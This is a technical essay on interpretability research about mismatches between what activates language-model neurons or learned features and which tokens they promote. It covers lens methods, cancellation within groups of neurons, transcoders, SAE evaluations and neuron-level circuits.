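The high figure for lens directions follows partly from how they are defined. A token's lens direction is the average direction in which a small change raises that token's final score the most. If later layers amplify some directions more than others, lens directions will therefore tend to be among the amplified ones. The figure of about 1 for neurons doesn't follow from how neurons are defined.

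That figure makes it less likely that a typical neuron sends a strong signal of its own to the next MLP layer, as the grief neuron did in the example. It doesn't rule out the account, though, because the measurement leaves out everything else in the stream, and a later neuron may react only to the combined output of many neurons. The measurement also covers only the next MLP layer. Near the start of the middle band, attention layers had moderately stronger connections to neurons' output vectors than to random directions, but these connections soon weakened. The reported figures are also medians, so a minority of neurons could still have a strong influence on their own.

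### Putting an output vector through the lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues say the lens can be applied to weights and feature directions as well as activations, and they used it on the output vectors of SAE features in Claude. One feature fires on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane". Its top lens tokens include "limits" and "Limit", which match those phrases well even though the model isn't about to output "limit" there.

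Most features don't have such a clear list. Excluding features that mainly promote the immediate next token, at most about 15 percent of features in any layer passed the researchers' kurtosis threshold. Features below the threshold often track details of syntax or layout, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation or the loop variable in code. The top lens tokens for these examples were unrelated to what activated them. So for most SAE features, accounting for the average effect of later layers still doesn't produce a token list that could match the input explanation.

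The same calculation for a neuron is W_U J_ℓ w_out. To test a mismatch, it would be useful to compare the input explanation with both the ordinary output-token list and the list from the lens. If the lens moved "sorrow" to the top of the grief neuron's list and "smile" well down, the way later layers react to the neuron's output would plausibly explain the mismatch.

Like the ordinary list, the test needs a baseline. In early layers, the lens directions for different tokens lie mostly within a small subspace of the stream, so many unrelated output vectors might produce similar lists. A theme that also appears for other neurons in the layer is therefore weak evidence about this one.

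Averaging over passages is a bigger problem. Suppose the later neuron in the example reacts only on text about funerals, which makes up 10 percent of the passages used to compute the lens. Its average reaction is then −0.04 for "smile" and +0.1 for "sorrow". The lens gives "smile" a score of 0.46 and "sorrow" a score of 0.1, so "smile" stays at the top. On the eulogies where the grief neuron fires, the total effects are 0.1 for "smile" and 1 for "sorrow". Funeral text would realistically be a smaller share of the passages, and the lens would then hardly differ from the projection. Averaging the derivatives only over positions where the grief neuron is active could reduce this problem.

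Derivatives also describe only small changes. A later ReLU neuron with an input of −1 has a derivative of zero, so the lens shows no effect. But if the grief neuron's output raises that input by 3, the later neuron's activation rises from 0 to 2, and ablation captures this change.

The lens also has one direction per token, so it shows concepts with longer names only in pieces. In one example from the study, "photosynthesis" appears as "phot". The researchers tried to fix this with a version built from text in which a given word or phrase comes next. It could find longer names, but it sometimes jumped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Even among single words, they couldn't interpret some lists.

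### How much of the mismatch this could explain

If later layers cause many of the mismatches, a neuron's input explanation should agree better with its total effect than with its output-token list. The comparison by Gur-Arieh and colleagues allows a weak test of this, because their steering-based descriptions include the effects of later layers. Those descriptions predicted activations only about three points better than descriptions from the vocabulary projection for Llama's neurons, and they did worse for Gemma's residual features. These results don't suggest that most mismatches disappear once the effects of later layers are included.

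But steering forced each neuron to a high activation on random passages. If later layers respond only when the text also contains other evidence, as with the neuron that responds only when there is a funeral, steering on random text would mostly miss their response. A fairer test would ablate the neuron on text that naturally activates it.

Mismatches should also be more common in early layers, because more layers follow them. Geva and colleagues found almost no agreement there, but that may be because the output-token lists from early layers are unreadable. This is a serious possibility, since both kinds of lens are noisy at those depths.

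Ablation can distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't require interpreting the output vector. The researcher would ablate the grief neuron on eulogies and let the later layers recompute. If "sorrow" becomes less likely and "smile" hardly changes, later layers are turning the neuron's output into predictions that fit its input. If "smile" falls by about as much as the direct effect predicts, the neuron does promote "smile" there, and the mismatch has some other cause.

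## Does the mismatch disappear in groups of neurons or learned features?

Later layers read the residual stream only after every neuron in the layer has added its output vector, so other neurons may cancel one neuron's effect on a word. The grief neuron could have "smile" as its top output token and still belong to a group whose combined output promotes "sorrow".

### How neurons cancel each other's words

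Suppose a stream has two coordinates, one for grief and one for cheerfulness. The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "sorrow" and (0, 1.5) for "smile". Neuron A writes (1, 1), neuron B writes (1, −1), and both have an activation of 1 on a eulogy.

| | Output | Change in "sorrow" | Change in "smile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | (1, 1) | +1 | +1.5 |
| Neuron B | (1, −1) | +1 | −1.5 |
| Both | (2, 0) | +2 | 0 |

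"Smile" tops neuron A's list, but the two neurons together promote only "sorrow", because adding their outputs cancels everything except the part they share. This cancellation depends on how strongly each neuron fires. If neuron B fires at half strength, the sum is (1.5, 0.5), and "smile" still rises by 0.75.

Training could produce neuron A because it is useful in more than one combination. Suppose a neuron C writes (−1, 1), and A and C fire together on wedding speeches. Their sum is (0, 2), which raises "smile" by 3 and leaves "sorrow" unchanged. Neuron A then contributes something like "strong emotion" to both kinds of text, and its partner determines which emotion the layer writes.

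The cancellation doesn't have to be this exact. Suppose 400 neurons fire together with an activation of 1, and each writes a part of length 0.1 in a shared direction and a part of length 1 in its own random direction. The shared parts add up to 40, while the random parts mostly cancel, leaving a sum of length about √400 = 20. The total has a cosine of about 0.89 with the shared direction, compared with 0.1 for each neuron. If a token has a cosine of 0.7 with the shared direction, its cosine is about 0.07 with a single neuron's output and 0.63 with the total. In Llama-3.1-8B, 0.07 is the noise floor, so the group could strongly promote a word that doesn't stand out in any of the 400 neurons' top-token lists.

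We can check whether other neurons in the layer cancel the grief neuron's effect on "smile" by multiplying each neuron's output vector by that neuron's activation on a eulogy, adding the results and reading the sum as tokens. If "smile" is no longer near the top, other neurons have cancelled it. But a whole layer does many things at once, so its sum may be hard to read too. Knowing which neurons belong together would help.

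### Splitting a layer into groups of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, look for groups of neurons that repeatedly fire together. They record the activations of one layer in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token of text, and approximate it as a product:

A ≈ ZY

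Each column of Z is a feature, given as a list of weights, one for each neuron. The matrix Y gives the amount of each feature at each token. These amounts can't be negative, so features can only be added together, although the neuron weights within a feature can be negative. To keep the groups small, the method sets all but the largest weights in each feature to zero.

For the three neurons above, suppose one feature is (1, 1, 0), meaning neurons A and B, and another is (1, 0, 1), meaning A and C. Activations of (2, 2, 0) on a eulogy are then two units of the first feature. Activations of (3, 1, 2), perhaps from a wedding speech that remembers a dead grandparent, are one unit of the first and two of the second. A feature's output vector is the sum of its neurons' output vectors, which is (2, 0) for the first feature and (0, 2) for the second. Both features therefore have sensible token lists,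 even though neuron A doesn't.

Shafran and colleagues tested features from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 small, usually 100 per layer. To test input explanations, they had GPT-4o mini describe the text that activated each feature, then tested the descriptions on new sentences, much as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did. More than 75 percent of features passed, while about half would pass by chance. The features did about as well as those from public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and sometimes better.

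To test how the features affect output, they steered the model with each feature after the prompt "I think that", and GPT-4o mini rated how well the generated text expressed the described concept and how fluent it was. The features scored higher than SAE features in every layer tested, and they often matched or beat directions computed from sentences written to express the concept.

In later layers, the researchers described these features using activating text for the input test and top and bottom output tokens for the steering test, so a feature could pass both tests with two unrelated descriptions. In early layers, they used the description from activating text for both tests. The steered text expressed the concept relatively well, though it was somewhat less fluent, which is better evidence that the input and output descriptions agree. The scoring is lenient, however, because it keeps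 the best result from seven steering strengths and both signs of the feature, so a feature that suppresses its concept can still pass.

### Seven days from shared neurons

Weekday names give the clearest example of neurons working in combination. The features for the seven days share a core set of neurons, and each day also has some neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, Shafran and colleagues amplified the core neurons and each day's own neurons separately, and measured how the logits of all seven days changed. The last row of the table is the sum of the two measured rows, a rough estimate of the effect of amplifying both sets together.

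| Amplified neurons | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Tuesday's own | −3.3 | 0.5 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

The core neurons promote all seven days, Friday slightly more than the others. The Tuesday-specific neurons barely promote "Tuesday" and mainly suppress the other days. Only the combined effect of the two groups clearly favours Tuesday.

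One of Tuesday's own neurons could therefore show the mismatch typical of suppression neurons, with "Tuesday" as its input explanation and unrelated words as its top output tokens. The other days don't all follow the pattern so closely. Thursday's own neurons raise "Thursday" by 4.5 and "Wednesday" by 0.6.

The groups also form a hierarchy. Saturday and Sunday share more neurons with each other than with weekdays, and when Shafran and colleagues reapplied the method to the features it had found in GPT-2 small, features for single days merged into broader ones such as "weekend". However, the method can find different features depending on its starting values, and the researchers tried no more than a few hundred features per layer, far fewer than a typical SAE has.

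### Transcoders keep reading and writing apart

Another approach replaces the neurons altogether. A transcoder is a wider MLP layer that researchers train to copy the original layer's output while using few of its units at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models by minimizing:

loss = |MLP(x) − TC(x)|² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

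Here TC(x) is the transcoder's output. The first term penalizes its difference from the MLP layer's output, and the second keeps most features inactive. An SAE trained on a layer's output describes only that output, whereas a transcoder feature has one vector that reads the layer's input and another that writes to its output. Neither term rewards a match between these two vectors, so they can disagree as much as in an ordinary MLP layer.

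Transcoder features seem fairly easy to describe from their inputs. The researchers looked at the top excerpts for 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern for 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference too small to mean much. They judged only what activates each feature, so the comparison can't show whether a feature's outputs match its input description.

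A transcoder also offers a way to describe an output without using tokens. If we hold attention fixed, an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later feature at the same position is:

contribution = activation × (earlier output vector · later reading vector)

The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. If the earlier feature has an activation of 3 and the dot product is 0.5, the earlier feature adds 1.5 to the later feature's input. A feature whose top tokens make no sense may still have a clear list of later features that it switches on.

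Dunefsky and colleagues used these connections to study how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. They kept only the features or neurons in MLP layer 10 whose activations varied most across 100 such prompts, and ablated the rest. With fewer than 24 units, transcoder features preserved the behaviour better than neurons did. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, apparently because it raised all two-digit numbers about equally, and performance recovered when they removed it. Even the full transcoder didn't quite match the original model.

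The most active features in this example fire on years in a certain range and promote the years after it. For example, a feature might fire on numbers in the thirties and promote numbers from forty upwards. Its input explanation and its top tokens must name different numbers, because a feature that promoted the number it detected would give the wrong answer. Using features instead of neurons makes the rule easier to see here, but the two descriptions still differ.

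### Do learned features separate concepts better?

SAEs do have an advantage on the input side. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how differently a unit activates on different classes of text, such as news about sport and news about business. For k classes, the score of one unit is:

score = √((H(mixture) − average H(class)) / log₂ k)

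H is the entropy of a distribution of activations, and the mixture weights all the classes equally. The score is 0 if a unit has the same distribution of activations for every class and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. The table gives the averages for Gemma-2-2B and for two SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

| Classes | Base model | Smaller SAE | Larger SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
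| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBpedia) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The SAEs score higher on every dataset, but by much less on emotions, the case closest to the grief neuron. Part of the gain may come from a scoring rule. A unit scores 1 whenever all its activations come from a single class, so a sparse feature that fired only once would count as perfectly separated.

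In this study, the base model's units are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, not MLP neurons, so the comparison doesn't show how MLP neurons would have scored.

The score also doesn't measure a feature's effect on the output. Fereidouni and colleagues did test the effects of removing a concept by measuring how much the model's performance dropped on one class compared with the others. When they fully switched off the units most active on a class, SAE features were more selective than the base model's coordinates in only 19 of 40 comparisons. When they instead suppressed each activation according to how typical it was of the class, SAE features were more selective in 38 of 40. Many SAE features therefore seem to be used for several classes at different strengths, so an explanation that names only one class would be incomplete.

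### Features that match on both sides are rare

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested whether SAE features have matching inputs and outputs. They sampled 100 features per layer from SAEs trained on the residual stream, for a total of 2,600 features in Gemma-2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma-2 9B. They gave each feature two scores based on its 20 top output tokens.

- **The input score** is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear among those 20. If a feature fires on "hair" and "hair" is on its list, the score goes up.
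- **The output score** shows whether the feature really promotes its list. The researchers force the feature to a very high activation after the prompt "In my experience," and take the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, with a small correction for its rank. They then subtract the same figure for the normal run.

Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third showed the reverse pattern, and those in between mostly scored low on both. In a plot of the two scores, most features lie close to one axis or the other. Arad and colleagues don't count the features that lie away from both axes, but they report that about 60 percent of features have an output score below 0.01. At most about 40 percent could therefore score even modestly on both.

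This is surprising because an SAE is trained to reproduce its own input. A feature's output vector is supposed to be the part of the stream that the feature detected, rather than something new computed from it. Switching from neurons to features should therefore have removed any mismatch that comes from the layer's own computation. The activating text and the output tokens still differ because the stream at the current token can already represent a different word that the model is about to produce.

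Two features in Gemma-2 2B, one from an early layer and one from a late layer, illustrate this. The first, in layer 8, fires on "primary" and has "primary" at the top of its list, which gives it an input score of 0.82. Forcing it to a high activation makes the model write "school school school", as though "primary" had just appeared in the text, so its output score is only 0.000005. The second, in layer 22, has "hair" at the top of its list. Steering it produces sentences about hair, and its output score is 0.81, but none of its top activating tokens are on the list. It may well fire on words that come before "hair", which would be a complete failure by the input score's measure.

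Even for the few features that score well on both the input and output sides, the model's output tends to be what follows the detected word. One feature fires on "contact" and has "contact" at the top of its output token list, but steering it makes the model write "lenses", which is further down the list. Another fires on "mission" and promotes "statement".

The two scores compare exact tokens, so they are much stricter than the comparison of descriptions by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. They also cover only residual-stream SAEs and one model family. They are still useful for steering. Keeping only features with high output scores roughly doubled the number of words from the feature's list that appeared in the steered text, and made SAE steering two to three times as effective on a standard benchmark.

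Learned features, like neurons, need to be read in combination, because they can also work against each other. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering doesn't steadily improve as one adds more of the features that a selection method ranks highest. Beyond some number, features with little or negative effect outweigh the helpful ones. Replacing half of the top features with random lower-ranked ones sometimes improved steering.

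### The case for ordinary neurons

If learned features have mismatches too, researchers may not have needed to give up on neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers did so because of an unfair comparison. A circuit is a small part of a model that is enough to produce some behaviour, and earlier work had found that circuits of SAE features were far smaller than circuits of neurons. But the "neurons" in that work were coordinates of the MLP layer's output, where the output matrix has already mixed the activations of individual neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

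Their main task is subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", and if "athlete" becomes plural, the preference should reverse. The researchers used four kinds of sentence, with 300 pairs of each to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

To decide which neurons belong in the circuit, they gave every neuron a score:

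score = (activation on the original − activation on the altered sentence) × slope

The slope is how fast the logit difference between the two verbs changes with the neuron's activation. If the activation is 3 for the singular and 1 for the plural, and the slope is 0.2, the score is 0.4.

The slope is hard to estimate because a large model is far from linear. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages it over several steps between the two activations and can be noisy. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which computes the slope in a simplified copy of the model. RelP freezes the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation and part of each activation function at their values for the current sentence. It also halves the slope wherever two varying quantities multiply each other, as in a gated neuron, to avoid counting the same contribution twice. RelP needs one backward pass through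 the model, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten.

They then tested each circuit in the original model by setting every neuron outside it to its average activation:

faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit − gap with all units averaged) / (gap in the full model − gap with all units averaged)

The gap is the logit difference between the right verb and the wrong one. If it is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also ran the reverse test, averaging only the circuit and checking that the preference disappeared.

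With RelP, about 200 neurons, less than 0.05 percent of those in the model, were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. This count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units. SAE features from MLP outputs needed circuits of about the same size, even though those circuits could include the SAE's reconstruction error. Neurons have no such error and require no extra training. The neuron circuits also stayed small when the method had no altered sentences for comparison, and results from two Gemma models were consistent with these findings.

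The connections between neurons are less sparse. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and kept only the strongest links between them, they needed about 100,000 links to reach a faithfulness of 80 percent. That is too many links for a person to follow in a diagram, though a list of 200 neurons is short enough to read.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also repeated a well-known study that had used cross-layer transcoders, a later kind of transcoder whose features can write to several layers. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 257 neurons passed the threshold for influence on the answer. The researchers picked out 23 that had especially meaningful descriptions from Choi and colleagues and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say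 a capital" and "say Austin".

They then scaled the activations in each group up or down. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, in ways that fitted their labels, but the "state" group did not. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still named state capitals, but of other states. Scaling a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could change the top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 similar questions.

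This is good evidence that single neurons can have a recognizable role in a computation, but weaker evidence that their descriptions are complete or that their inputs and outputs match. The powerful neuron's description is the word "is" in statements about state capitals, and its role is to help produce the name of a capital, so it is another link from context to the next word. A neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. One in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'", which isn't enough to guess its part in this answer.

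The other 234 neurons also influence the answer, but the researchers don't assign them to any of the six groups. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they later built *ADAG* to group and describe the neurons automatically. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a 20-hour exploratory study posted online, also notes that explanations of such circuits rely on a few hand-picked neurons.

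That study looked at Gemma-2-2B and found that most neurons had no obvious pattern, but a few had large effects. The author ran the model on prompts that lead to "Sacramento" and to "Austin", and copied the activation of one layer-19 neuron from the first run into the second. The logit of "Sacramento" rose by 5.7, and its probability went from almost nothing to 15 percent. A neuron in layer 18 seemed to respond to many different things, but moderate increases in its activation reliably favoured "Austin" over "the" by about 0.1 to 0.15 logits. Large changes in either direction had the opposite effect. These results come from a handful of prompts, but they are consistent with neurons having a clear effect on one answer and no simple description.

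### Neurons for rare words

A group of neurons can also share a role that isn't tied to a topic. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, ablated neurons one at a time in the last MLP layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models and measured the change in prediction error on rare tokens. About 1 percent of the neurons had much larger effects than the rest. No such group appeared for common tokens.

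These neurons have a modest tendency to act together. Liu and colleagues counted how many independent directions they needed to capture 95 percent of the variation in the group's activations, and divided by the number of neurons. If all the neurons varied independently and equally, the result would be 0.95. It was between 0.72 and 0.81 for the rare-token neurons, and between 0.82 and 0.90 for random groups.

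The paper concludes that these neurons don't form a separate module. The best evidence is that the model attends to earlier text in much the same way for rare and common tokens, and that ablating an attention head chosen for its influence changed the rare-token neurons no more than ablating a random head. Only ablating all the heads in a layer had a large effect, so no attention heads seem to be dedicated to these neurons.

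The test for clusters is less convincing. It measures whether the rare-token neurons divide into clusters among themselves, not whether the whole group is separate from the rest of the layer. The rare-token neurons scored higher than random neurons in all five models (0.31 versus 0.19 in one, 0.39 versus 0.17 in another), but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the five. This looks more like an inconclusive result than evidence against clusters.

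A neuron that helps shift probability between rare and common words could have almost any unusual words at the top of its output-token list. Because rarity isn't a subject, those words wouldn't match the neuron's input explanation or each other.

### Which unit should we use?

The two sides of this dispute mostly measure different things. Arora and colleagues show that a few neurons are enough to control an answer. Supporters of learned features argue that each feature is simpler to describe than a neuron, at least in terms of its input. Both can be true, because a neuron can strongly affect one answer and also do many other things.

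The agreement task makes those other things easy to miss. It measures only the logit of one verb minus the logit of another, so it leaves out any effect a neuron has equally on both verbs or on the rest of the vocabulary. If we scored the eulogy example only by "sorrow" against some unaffected word, neurons A and B would each contribute 1, and we wouldn't see that they affect "smile" differently. A circuit of 200 neurons could contain many with confusing token lists and still pass both tests.

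Neurons now look like a reasonable first choice for finding which parts of a model produce an answer. They are the model's own units, they leave no reconstruction error, and on this evidence the task takes no more neurons than SAE features. To describe a computation in words, it seems better to interpret the neurons that fire together as one sum. The weekday neurons illustrate this, as do the six vowel neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama, where ablating any one made almost no difference.

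Reading sums should remove the mismatches caused by cancellation. It can't remove those that arise when a unit detects one thing and predicts another, such as detecting "primary" and predicting "school", or detecting a year and predicting later years. These seem to be common in every kind of unit researchers have tried. The relative number of the two kinds of mismatch is unknown. To find out, someone would have to test neurons, groups of neurons and transcoder features from the same layer on the same text, and check whether each unit's activating passages predict what it writes.
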